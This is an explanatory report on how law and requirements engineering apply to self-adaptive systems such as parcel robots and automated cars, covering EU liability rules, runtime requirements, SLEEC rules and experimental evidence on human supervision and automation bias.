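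Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidance, explains that a deployer must report an incident in the developer's place if it cannot reach the developer, for instance because the developer has not answered within 24 hours. Component suppliers also have to agree in writing with the developer on the information and access the developer needs, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule.

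### Product liability

Developers owe their duties under the AI Act mainly to authorities. For a pedestrian seeking compensation for a broken leg, the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is more useful. It applies to individual products marketed after 9 December 2026, so unlike the AI Act, it covers new units of an old design. Each EU country must write the directive into its own law, and products marketed earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

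The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

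Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. This defence would have suited makers of self-adaptive systems well. The parcel robot, for example, left the factory with a speed limit of 4 km/h and learned the dangerous one later. The new directive removes the defence when the defect is due to software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer who can still send updates generally has that control. A developer who cuts the connection after sale might regain the defence, but a court could still find that the robot was defective from the start because it had no limit on what it could learn.

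A court can also help victims by ordering the developer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Victims cannot rely on a breach of the delayed AI Act requirements until those requirements apply.

Even if the courier firm helped cause the accident by choosing bad settings, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from the developer, who may then try to recover part of it from the firm. A firm that substantially modifies a robot outside the developer's control and then puts it back into service can be liable as a manufacturer. Otherwise the pedestrian can sue the firm only under national law, which often requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew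 it in 2025.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more simply, to one company for each authorised self-driving vehicle. That company must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The duty is the same whether the vehicle's behaviour changed through an update or through learning. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The scheme is not yet fully in force, and in 2025 the government was aiming for the second half of 2027.

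Under an earlier British law from 2018, the insurer first compensates the victims of a self-driving car and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The insurer may refuse to compensate policyholders for their own injuries if these were caused by software changes that the policy prohibits, or by failing to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. The law divides responsibility clearly between developer and user, but it covers only road vehicles and assumes that a person or company makes the software changes.

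The United States has no general federal law with duties like those in the AI Act. The FDA authorises medical devices before sale, whereas carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The federal vehicle agency can order a recall later. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California, for example, requires permits that specify the operational domain. Compensation for injuries depends mostly on state law.

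Rules for parcel robots differ by state. Pennsylvania allows them to travel at up to 12 miles per hour (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas, so a robot there could learn to triple its speed from the 6 km/h in the earlier example without breaking the limit. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but it does not require the developer to record or assess what the robot learns. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so state rules on AI may also change.

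## How do legal duties become requirements that a system can check?

A public authority can reduce the risk of a self-adaptive system only if it can find out what the system did and why. *Trustworthy "blackbox" Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak, 2023) argues that such systems must be able to justify their goals and reasoning to outsiders afterwards, and links this accountability to how authorities detect and mitigate risks. It therefore calls for engineers to write "open communication requirements" for systems that interact closely with people.

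One example is a semi-autonomous heavy vehicle in a mine. A remote operator watches the vehicle and takes over when prompted. Bad weather can blind the vehicle's sensors, and its training data may not cover the scene ahead, so it should hand over control when its confidence is low. Software could also measure whether the operator is paying attention. The operator should know the vehicle's current limits at all times, which helps to prevent accidents and to audit any that happen.

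The paper is short and does not write out any of these requirements. It doesn't specify how low the vehicle's confidence must fall before it hands over, how quickly it must tell the operator, or what an authority should receive. It also leaves data governance, differences between national laws and agreement with practitioners to later work. An engineer could fill part of the gap with a requirement such as "If the obstacle detector's confidence stays below 80% for one second, the vehicle must slow to 5 km/h and tell the operator which sensor is affected within another second." Software can check this requirement, but someone still has to justify the 80% threshold.

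Published frameworks for ethical AI offered developers little help. *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2023) examined four systematic reviews, some covering more than 100 frameworks. Many frameworks left out requirements engineering. One focused so much on company procedures that a company might comply on paper without changing how its product behaves. As far as the researchers knew, none allowed for guidelines that change over time.

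The review makes eight recommendations, including quality measures for requirements, fixed ways of settling conflicts between principles, and regular re-checks of systems in operation. Another is for standards bodies and authorities to write a shared glossary. This seems the most useful of the eight for an inspector, because a developer can meet its own definition of "human oversight" and still fail the authority's. The review did not test the recommendations, and it predates the final AI Act.

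### From a duty to a running check

The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires that a machine be unable to change its settings in a hazardous way, even while it is learning. Turning this rule into a check for the parcel robot takes five steps.

Somebody first has to interpret the duty by deciding what counts as a hazard, for example any situation in which the robot could not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The next step is to write a requirement that rules out such situations: "The robot must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest person."

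The third step is to make the requirement measurable. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier example of following distances, the robot's stopping distance in metres at a speed of v metres per second is

d = 0.3v + v²/4

At 6 km/h, the formula gives a stopping distance of 1.2 metres, but it assumes that the person stands still. Somebody walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers another 1.6 metres while it stops, so the robot would have to start braking when the person is 2.8 metres away. Both are defensible readings of the same duty, but the second requires more than twice the distance. An engineer should not choose between them alone, and the authority should be able to see who made the choice.

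In the fourth step, the developer assigns the requirement to parts of the system. A monitor can check the measured distance against the formula many times a second and brake when the distance is too short. The managing system can use the same formula as an adaptation goal and reject any combination of speed and following distance that leaves too little room. Without that goal, the robot could choose a setting that forces the monitor to brake constantly.

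The last step is to record evidence. Each record should contain the measured speed and distance, the setting in use, the version of the requirement and the legal provision behind it. An inspector could then trace a near miss to that provision. If the provision changed, the developer could find every requirement that depends on it. The same records can provide evidence for a safety case that the system completes while it is in use.

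These steps produce a runtime requirement. *Modeling Uncertainty and Evolving Self-Adaptive Software* (2017) adds that the system should be able to work out how far it meets such a requirement.

### Who does the translating?

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) likens compliance with the AI Act to a requirements engineering problem, because somebody has to interpret abstract duties, assign them to responsible people and turn them into controls. Language models can now do some of this work. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that stores the Act as a network of linked provisions. A language model splits the provisions into single norms, such as obligations and prohibitions. Article 10(2), a paragraph on data, contains ten such norms. The tool then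 uses a product's documentation to determine the product's risk level and write requirements for it, citing the norms behind each one. A second model checks the results.

The researchers ran the tool on a program that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. It produced 250 requirements, and five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37. The majority judged nearly all of these correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. The experts agreed less about how the Act classifies the scan program. Three agreed with the tool that it is high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell.

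This is encouraging evidence for the first two steps, but the raters were ethics researchers, not a panel of lawyers, and the requirements still need thresholds and monitors. The tool also depends on documentation. Of the 44 facts it looks for, the documentation left 38 unknown for one program and 39 for the other. The study did not examine systems that change themselves, and the tool would not detect, for example, a new speed limit that a robot had learned since its developer wrote the documents.

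Interviews suggest that many organisations have trouble linking legal duties to evidence. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, half from industry and half from universities, and then surveyed 15 practitioners. The survey ended in March 2026, less than five months before the AI Act's first high-risk duties were then due to start. Participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no structured way to record which duties applied, pass legal changes on to projects, or link each duty to evidence throughout a product's life. Participants saw promise in using language models to match duties to requirements, but had strong concerns about full automation.

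With so few participants, the study cannot show how common these gaps are. It was also about AI systems in general, not self-adaptive ones, for which a missing trail is a more serious problem. Engineers can reconstruct the trail for a fixed product shortly before an inspection, but for a product that has changed every night for a year, they would need records from each night.

### Requirements that may bend

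A self-adaptive system often cannot meet all its requirements at once. In heavy rain, for example, the parcel robot can drive slowly or deliver on time, but perhaps not both. RELAX, a language that Whittle and colleagues developed, lets engineers specify in advance which requirements the system may relax. According to *Software engineering for mobile applications, a survey on challenges and solutions* (2023), it separates requirements that the system must satisfy completely from those that it may satisfy in part.

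Engineers write flexible requirements with phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) discusses a smart fridge that should communicate with all the food packages inside it. The relaxed version requires it to communicate with AS MANY packages AS POSSIBLE, so one unreadable label no longer counts as a failure. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) explains that the RELAX language defines these phrases in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true.

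For the robot, the developer could declare the stopping-distance requirement fixed and relax the one on delivery time. Suppose a delivery scores 1 (fully satisfactory) if it takes up to 30 minutes and 0 (a failure) if it takes an hour, with the score falling evenly in between. A delivery that takes t minutes within that range scores (60 − t)/30, so 45 minutes scores 0.5. If the managing system has to keep the score above 0.4, it can choose any profile that delivers in under 48 minutes. The authority benefits because the developer has committed, before release, to sacrificing punctuality rather than safety.

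*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* criticises RELAX for vagueness, because AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE technically allows something to happen at any later time, and fuzzy logic only lets an engineer claim that a requirement is satisfied to some degree. This is a serious problem for an authority, since a robot that must give way to pedestrians "as early as possible" can hardly ever break the requirement. Relaxed requirements therefore need a hard limit, like the 48 minutes above, and a duty to protect people from injury is poorly suited to being relaxed at all.

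### Requirements about other requirements

*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) describes another way to relax a requirement, by letting the system fail it but limiting how often. The limit is a requirement about how often another requirement must be met. *Requirements-Driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) similarly describes monitoring as "meta-requirements" about whether other requirements hold while the system runs.

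For the parcel robot, the basic requirement could be to give way to a pedestrian within one second. A second requirement could be that the robot meets the first in at least 99% of encounters each week. With 2,000 encounters a week, it would be allowed up to 20 failures.

If the developer measured the 99% over a year instead, the robot could fail 1,040 times and still meet its target. All of those failures could fall in one fortnight, in which the robot would fail in about a quarter of its encounters. Averages can also hide a dangerous place. Suppose 100 of the week's encounters happen outside a primary school, and 15 of the week's 20 failures are among them. The robot meets its weekly target but gives way to only 85% of the people at the school. An authority should ask for separate limits for such places, just as the intensive-care alarm needed a separate limit for children.

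Developers can also use this kind of requirement to detect slow drift, by adding that the success rate must never fall more than half a percentage point below the rate at the first assessment.

A limit on failures can also guide decisions before anything has gone wrong. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rescue robot that finds people who have fallen during an evacuation and can either ask a bystander to help or call a professional. The robot seeks the option with the lowest expected cost that still meets a required probability of help arriving within a set time. Suppose help must arrive within five minutes with a probability of at least 90%. If bystanders agree only 60% of the time, and a professional called after a refusal would arrive too late, the robot must call a professional immediately, even though professionals are scarce.

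This calculation runs inside an adaptation loop, so the robot can repeat it as conditions change. In simulations with 150 to 700 people, evacuation times were only slightly different from those with no robot, and not significantly different from those when a professional was always called. The guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions are correct. If bystanders agree less often than estimated, help may arrive late more often than the requirement allows.

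### Rules with exceptions

Some duties depend on circumstances that are hard to express as a percentage. A care robot should call for help when somebody has fallen, but a person sitting on the floor by choice may not want an ambulance. For such cases, researchers write SLEEC rules, which take the form "when X then Y unless Z" and cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process. The developer lists what the robot can sense and do, then works with lawyers, ethicists, users and others to turn principles into rules. Software checks the rules against each other. The developer then builds the rules into the robot and finally verifies that it obeys them. If a stage cannot succeed even after revisions, the developer should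 cancel the project, and the researchers consider this a good outcome.

One example is a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot cannot sense "autonomy", so its rules instead use whether the person agrees to a call for help, which it can detect. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding somebody on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during a set period. Another requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

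The checking software found that these rules can conflict. If a person on the floor refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, one rule forbids the call that the other requires. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute, so the robot can still call before the two minutes are up. This removes the logical conflict, but the repaired rule, if read literally, could still make the robot wait up to a minute during a fire. An explicit exception for fire would be safer.

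A second check found that the robot could never call help for an unconscious person, who cannot consent. The researchers therefore limited the ban on calling without consent to people who respond. Checking the rules on paper had shown, before any real emergency, that the design lacked a way to tell whether a person responds, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anybody answers.

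### Three rules for the parcel robot

Suppose the developer, the city and a disability group agree on three rules for the parcel robot:

1. When a person is within 1 metre, then stand still, unless the person is walking away.
2. When the robot is blocking somebody's way, then clear the way within 10 seconds, unless the operator has told it to stay.
3. When a passer-by objects to being filmed, then delete the pictures of that person within a minute, unless there has been a collision, in which case keep them for the investigation.

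Now a wheelchair user wants to use the dropped kerb where the robot is waiting, and stops half a metre in front of it. She cannot get past until the robot moves. Rule 1 keeps it still while she is there, but rule 2 requires it to move within 10 seconds. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and a test in which pedestrians walk by would not reveal the problem.

Dropping rule 1 whenever the robot is in the way would settle the conflict, but the robot might then reverse into a child standing behind it. Both rules therefore have to change:

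1. When a person is within 1 metre, then stand still, unless the person is walking away or the robot is blocking somebody's way.
2. When the robot is blocking somebody's way, then back away at no more than 1 km/h and clear the way within 10 seconds, unless the operator has told it to stay or the space behind it is not clear, in which case stand still and call the operator.

At 1 km/h the robot travels 2.8 metres in 10 seconds, which should be enough to clear the ramp, so it can obey both rules. But the new version requires a camera or another sensor that covers the space behind the robot. The robot also has to distinguish somebody who wants to pass from somebody who is standing still, or people could make it reverse down the street by stepping in front of it.

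### Do such rules work in a running system?

Software can find such conflicts. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for lawyers, ethicists and others who may have no technical training. Besides conflicts, the tool can find rules that are redundant, too weak to prevent a harm users have named, or so strict that the system cannot do its job. Earlier studies tried the tool's components in nine cases.

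In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can enforce such rules while a system is running. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. One rule tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot should encourage them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it should ask on its screen what they want. If exercise has caused a physical problem, it should suspend the session and alert a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority, so the robot alerts a nurse about a physical problem even if the patient has also done too few repetitions.

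The researchers put the rules into a separate managing loop around the robot's normal software. In 750 test cases with random conditions, the loop chose the correct response every time. Choosing took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A parcel robot moving at 6 km/h would travel about 13 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so this design suits rules of conduct better than emergency braking.

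These tests show that the software follows the rules as written, but not that a robot would recognise a patient in pain, because the researchers fed the conditions directly into the software. The tests also do not show that the rules are the right ones. Four academics who had published on such rules reviewed them and suggested improvements, but no patients or nurses took part.

People can also replace this robot's rules while it is running, which is convenient when the law changes. But a new rule file can change the robot's behaviour as much as new software can, so an authority should treat it as an update from the manufacturer.

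Even a mathematically verified monitor depends on its sensors. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that work alongside people. The monitor is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It calculates the risk level and selects an action, but the paper does not cover how sensors collect the data. This limit is especially important for systems that learn in use. If the parcel robot adjusts its person detector, the condition "when a person is within 1 metre" may start to apply in different situations even though its wording stays the same. An authority that approves a set of rules should therefore also set a minimum accuracy for detecting each condition in them.

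*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes combining SLEEC rules with fuzzy logic, much as RELAX does for other requirements. This could keep the parcel robot from changing its behaviour abruptly when a pedestrian moves from 1.01 to 0.99 metres away. But an inspector would find it harder to establish that the robot had broken a rule.

### Who resolves the conflicts?

Software can find a conflict between two values, but people have to decide which should take priority, and the result depends on who takes part. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) studied a self-adaptive network of sensors that patients wear. They wrote values such as autonomy as goals, alongside goals for monitoring and adaptation, and automatically translated all of them into SLEEC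 rules. An extended version of LEGOS-SLEEC then found that when a patient withdraws consent to full tracking while the system is monitoring them outdoors, one rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue.

Two requirements engineers negotiated a solution with the system's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. They decided to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

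The researchers see this as early evidence that their method supports negotiation. It also shows how easily negotiation can favour those who take part. The session included no patient, doctor or lawyer, and its outcome was that the system would continue to collect data even though the patient had withdrawn consent. A data protection authority might well reject that outcome. The record of evidence should therefore show who agreed to each compromise as well as what they agreed.

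In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) propose including regulators among the stakeholders from the start. Their plan links each legal or ethical concern to a specific requirements document and to the people responsible for it. They have not evaluated the plan yet. One of their sample entries, "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", shows how easily a requirement can repeat a legal duty without making it easier to check.

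Human oversight must also be turned into checkable requirements, because a system cannot check "a person supervises the robot." In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose treating oversight as its own category of requirements, like security or privacy. Engineers fill in a table that connects what the system does, the role of the person involved, the resulting gap in responsibility, and a requirement to close that gap.

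An entry for the parcel robot might start with the fact that the managing system can switch the robot's profile at any time. The operator at the courier firm is responsible for the robot but cannot see which profile it is using. The requirement could then be that the operator's screen shows every switch within two seconds and has a button to reverse it. A monitor can check whether each switch appears on time, and the log can show whether the button worked.

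In a user study, experts rated requirements from this method higher on average than those from an established one on six of seven quality measures. The biggest gains were in consistency and in how easily a reader could trace each requirement to its origin. But most participants were students, and the method has not yet been tried in a real industrial project. The study also concerned software based on generative AI rather than machines that adapt among people. Better-written oversight requirements also do not guarantee that the operator will notice a problem.

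### Law written for people

All these techniques assume that somebody can state a duty precisely, but lawmakers rarely write with that in mind. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) criticises current standards for being "oriented solely for use by humans". People have to interpret these standards, which take human abilities and attitudes for granted. For example, regulations don't need to forbid pilots from crashing on purpose, because pilots want to survive, but software has no such instinct unless a developer supplies a substitute.

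Fisher and colleagues also thought there was no hope of getting a clean, complete formal specification by running existing algorithms on existing standards. The ratings for TERE4AI suggest that language models have since weakened this part of the objection. But TERE4AI produces sentences for people to review, and a sentence can accurately reflect the law without specifying whether the robot needs 1.2 or 2.8 metres.

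One way to find the unwritten requirements is to look at how authorities license people who do the same job. Fisher and colleagues suggest examining what the licence tests, what it assumes without testing, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified. This works well for pilots and drivers but helps less with the parcel robot, because couriers on foot usually need no licence. Almost everything they know about behaving on a pavement, such as not pushing between a parent and a small child, is untested common sense.

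Suppose that a fallen tree blocks the pavement. A courier would step into the road for a few metres, but the robot has a rule against entering it. One option is to add an exception to the rule, such as "unless the pavement is blocked and no vehicle is within 100 metres". A car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in about 7 seconds, and the robot covers 12 metres in that time, so the exception also needs a limit on the length of the detour. An inspector can examine and test a rule like this, but it covers only situations that somebody has foreseen. Calinescu and colleagues recall Alan Turing's warning that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

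Fisher and colleagues propose three layers of control. The lowest handles immediate reactions, the middle one follows rules, and the highest applies ranked principles when the situation is unusual and breaking a rule may be justified. For example, a failing drone should enter a forbidden but empty area if the alternative is to crash among people. However, an authority would have to approve a machine that decides when to break the law. The law may also be stricter than the developer expects. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life. If a robot uses such a layer, its log must record the reason for each exception, so that an inspector can distinguish a justified breach from one caused by a mistaken belief about the rules.

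The robot could instead stop and refer the decision to a person. This is the better answer for the fallen tree, because waiting harms nobody. It doesn't work when the robot has less than a second to react, and a large fleet would need many operators. If each robot refers one decision an hour and each answer takes two minutes, one operator working without a break can serve at most 30 robots. The developer should therefore treat a decision that is often referred as a sign that a rule is missing.

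Authorities could also publish machine-readable rules. Fisher and colleagues want regulators to specify what a system must do, what it must never do, and how much work it has to handle. The last requirement rules out systems that are safe but useless, such as an air traffic system that avoids every collision by grounding all aircraft, or an intensive-care alarm that never misses an emergency because it sounds all the time.

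An authority could easily publish speed limits, no-stopping zones and school hours as data. For words such as "reasonable" and "endanger", which are harder to express as data, it could publish test situations, such as the wheelchair user at the dropped kerb, with the expected outcome for each. Every developer would then work from the same interpretation, and the public would know who was responsible for it. However, an error in the official file would reach every robot in the city at once. A court might also interpret the law differently, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the court's interpretation or the file prevails, and each robot would have to record which version of the file it was using.

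## Does human supervision reduce the risk?

Human supervision reduces the risk from a self-adaptive system if the supervisor has time to react, understands what the system is doing and has the authority to stop it. In experiments, people often lack the time or the understanding. A system that changes is especially hard to supervise because supervisors learn from experience where the system fails, and a change can make that knowledge wrong. The human oversight that the EU AI Act will require therefore guarantees little reduction in risk by itself. Most of the experiments involve fixed systems or systems updated by their makers, and very few involve systems that learn in use.

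### Three forms of supervision

A supervisor may approve each action in advance, watch the system and step in when necessary, or look after several machines from a distance.

| Supervisor | Must notice | Must understand | Must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who approves each change of dose | Advice that does not fit the patient | Why the system could be wrong about this patient | Approve, alter or reject the dose | Usually minutes |
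| Driver who watches a car steer itself | A hazard that the car is not handling | What the car can and cannot do here | Brake or steer | Usually seconds |
| Operator who looks after 20 parcel robots | Which robot needs help first | Where that robot is and what it was doing | Give an instruction or stop the robot | Seconds to minutes, shared among all the robots |

The experiments below test the first two forms. For remote supervision, the earlier limit of 30 robots per operator ignores waiting. Suppose the requests come at random times, still once an hour per robot on average and two minutes each. With 20 robots, the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so about two requests in three arrive while the operator is helping another robot. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy and s is the length of a request, the average wait is

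ρs / 2(1 − ρ) = (0.67 × 2) / (2 × 0.33) ≈ 2 minutes

With ten robots, the average wait would be about 30 seconds. That is far too long for a pedestrian in front of a moving robot, so the robot needs to be able to stop safely on its own.

### How long drivers take to resume control

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond. They measure this time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A 2019 analysis of 520 cases, which they cite, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

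Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning, which may be too little. Some drivers take much longer than average to respond, and drivers still have to deal with the hazard after they first touch the brake. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning was on average six seconds longer than the takeover time. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds suggests a warning of almost nine seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 240 metres.

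Drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them, so Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and adjust the warning time to match. The warning time would then be an adaptation option, and an assessor would have to examine the prediction as well as the car's driving.

Laboratory experiments may overestimate how well ordinary drivers take over from automation. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which participants do a memory task while the car drives at 100 km/h. Each participant gets nine requests to take over, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation starts. A driver who expects a request within a minute is better prepared than one who has not had a request for months. Takeovers in real cars have sometimes been faster than in simulators. Liang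 and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported, but those drivers were probably trained testers.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied the use on real roads of partially automated cars, which the driver must watch all the time. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, 65.6% of them started before the system switched off. This is good evidence that many drivers watch and act without waiting for the system to hand over.

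In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has four seconds. In 78.5% of the cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

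The danger often keeps growing after a person takes control, so developers should keep collision protection active during the handover. This does not show that drivers made the situation worse, since brakes take time to work and nobody knows what the system would have done. The researchers collected only takeovers, so their data provide little information about drivers who should have taken over but didn't.

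### How often people accept wrong advice

A person who approves each action usually has more time than a driver but may still approve bad actions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other information contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians without advice misjudged 20 cases in 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

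Other experiments have found less bias, or the opposite problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A supervisor who rejects correct advice can make a good system less safe, for example by dismissing a correct warning about a drug. The experiment did not test whether people notice a problem that the system does not report, which matters more for somebody watching a robot.

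Results seem to depend heavily on who takes part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies without bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak bias. These findings are more reassuring about an experienced doctor than about an operator the courier firm has just hired.

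Experts can still go wrong when an AI's advice matches their own mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's estimate was similar to a pathologist's incorrect estimate, it reinforced the error. A system that keeps learning from its supervisor's decisions could make this reinforcement more common, because it might learn the supervisor's mistakes and then appear to confirm them independently.

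The design of the screen also affects how well people supervise a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If a doctor can approve a dose with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the developer has made automation bias more likely.

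The system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), a study with hospital staff, found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased the number of missed cases. Staff may have taken the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong. An intensive-care alarm should therefore display a clear message when it cannot assess a patient, because a missed case can be fatal.

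### Falling attention and false alarms

People find it hard to keep watching when nothing happens. Liang and colleagues explain that monotonous monitoring can cause fatigue, which lowers alertness and can turn into drowsiness. In four-week road trials by Reagan and colleagues (2021, 2025), drivers became more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel as they got used to partial automation. The trials used systems from 2017, and newer cars monitor drivers more closely.

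Simulator experiments suggest that drivers watch more carefully if they sometimes run into the system's limits. Improving the system so that it needs help less often may therefore make drivers less attentive when it does.

Under UN Regulation No. 171, from 2024, new partially automated cars must track the driver's eyes and warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than five seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time. A shorter limit would catch more inattentive drivers but also annoy drivers who were only reading a road sign.

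To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a monitor checks every ten seconds whether the driver is attentive, and the driver is inattentive 5% of the time. In 1,000 checks, or just under three hours, the driver is inattentive 50 times and attentive 950.

| Alarm setting | Lapses caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (catches 70% of lapses, false alarm in 1% of attentive checks) | 35 | about 10 | 21% |
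| Sensitive (catches 94% of lapses, false alarm in 10% of attentive checks) | 47 | 95 | 67% |

The sensitive setting catches 12 more lapses but produces about 85 more false alarms. If the driver gets used to the false alarms and ignores half of all alarms, only about 24 of the 47 warnings about real lapses will have any effect, fewer than the 35 from the cautious setting.

False alarms make up an even larger share when the driver is careful. If the driver is inattentive only 1% of the time, the sensitive setting gives about nine correct alarms and 99 false ones. A developer could reduce the annoyance by using a small light at the sensitive setting and a loud sound at the cautious one. If the managing system can adjust the sensitivity, the developer should also set a minimum, or the system might learn to stop giving warnings because drivers dismiss them.

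### When a better version makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

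Suppose there are 1,000 patients. The old version of the system makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor checks those cases and corrects 40 of the errors, leaving 10 wrong decisions. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whom the doctor no longer checks, so all 20 go uncorrected. The number of wrong decisions doubles even though the system makes 60% fewer errors.

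Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers, who had to find defective objects in a game with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer without the AI. The AI failed on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to distrust it.

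After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. The workers did better if the new version failed only on some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, but if it failed on new kinds of object, they did worse than workers who had received no update.

The payments help to explain this result. A worker who knew exactly when the AI was wrong could earn at most 0.2 cents more per object after the update (4 × 0.85 − 4 × 0.80), or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents. The game imitated work in which mistakes have serious consequences, so a team would suffer less in work where errors do little harm. The experiment is from 2019, but more accurate AI does not remove the problem as long as its errors can shift to different cases. The update came from the maker, whereas a system that learned every night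 could develop new weaknesses before its supervisor had discovered the old ones.

Supervisors may also fail to notice that a system has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) reports an experiment in which 252 people used face recognition to identify people in historical photographs. The software switched at random between an old model and a newer one, and participants had to judge whether it had changed since the previous task. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though the old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one only 20. When the model had stayed the same, participants thought it had changed in about 62% of cases.

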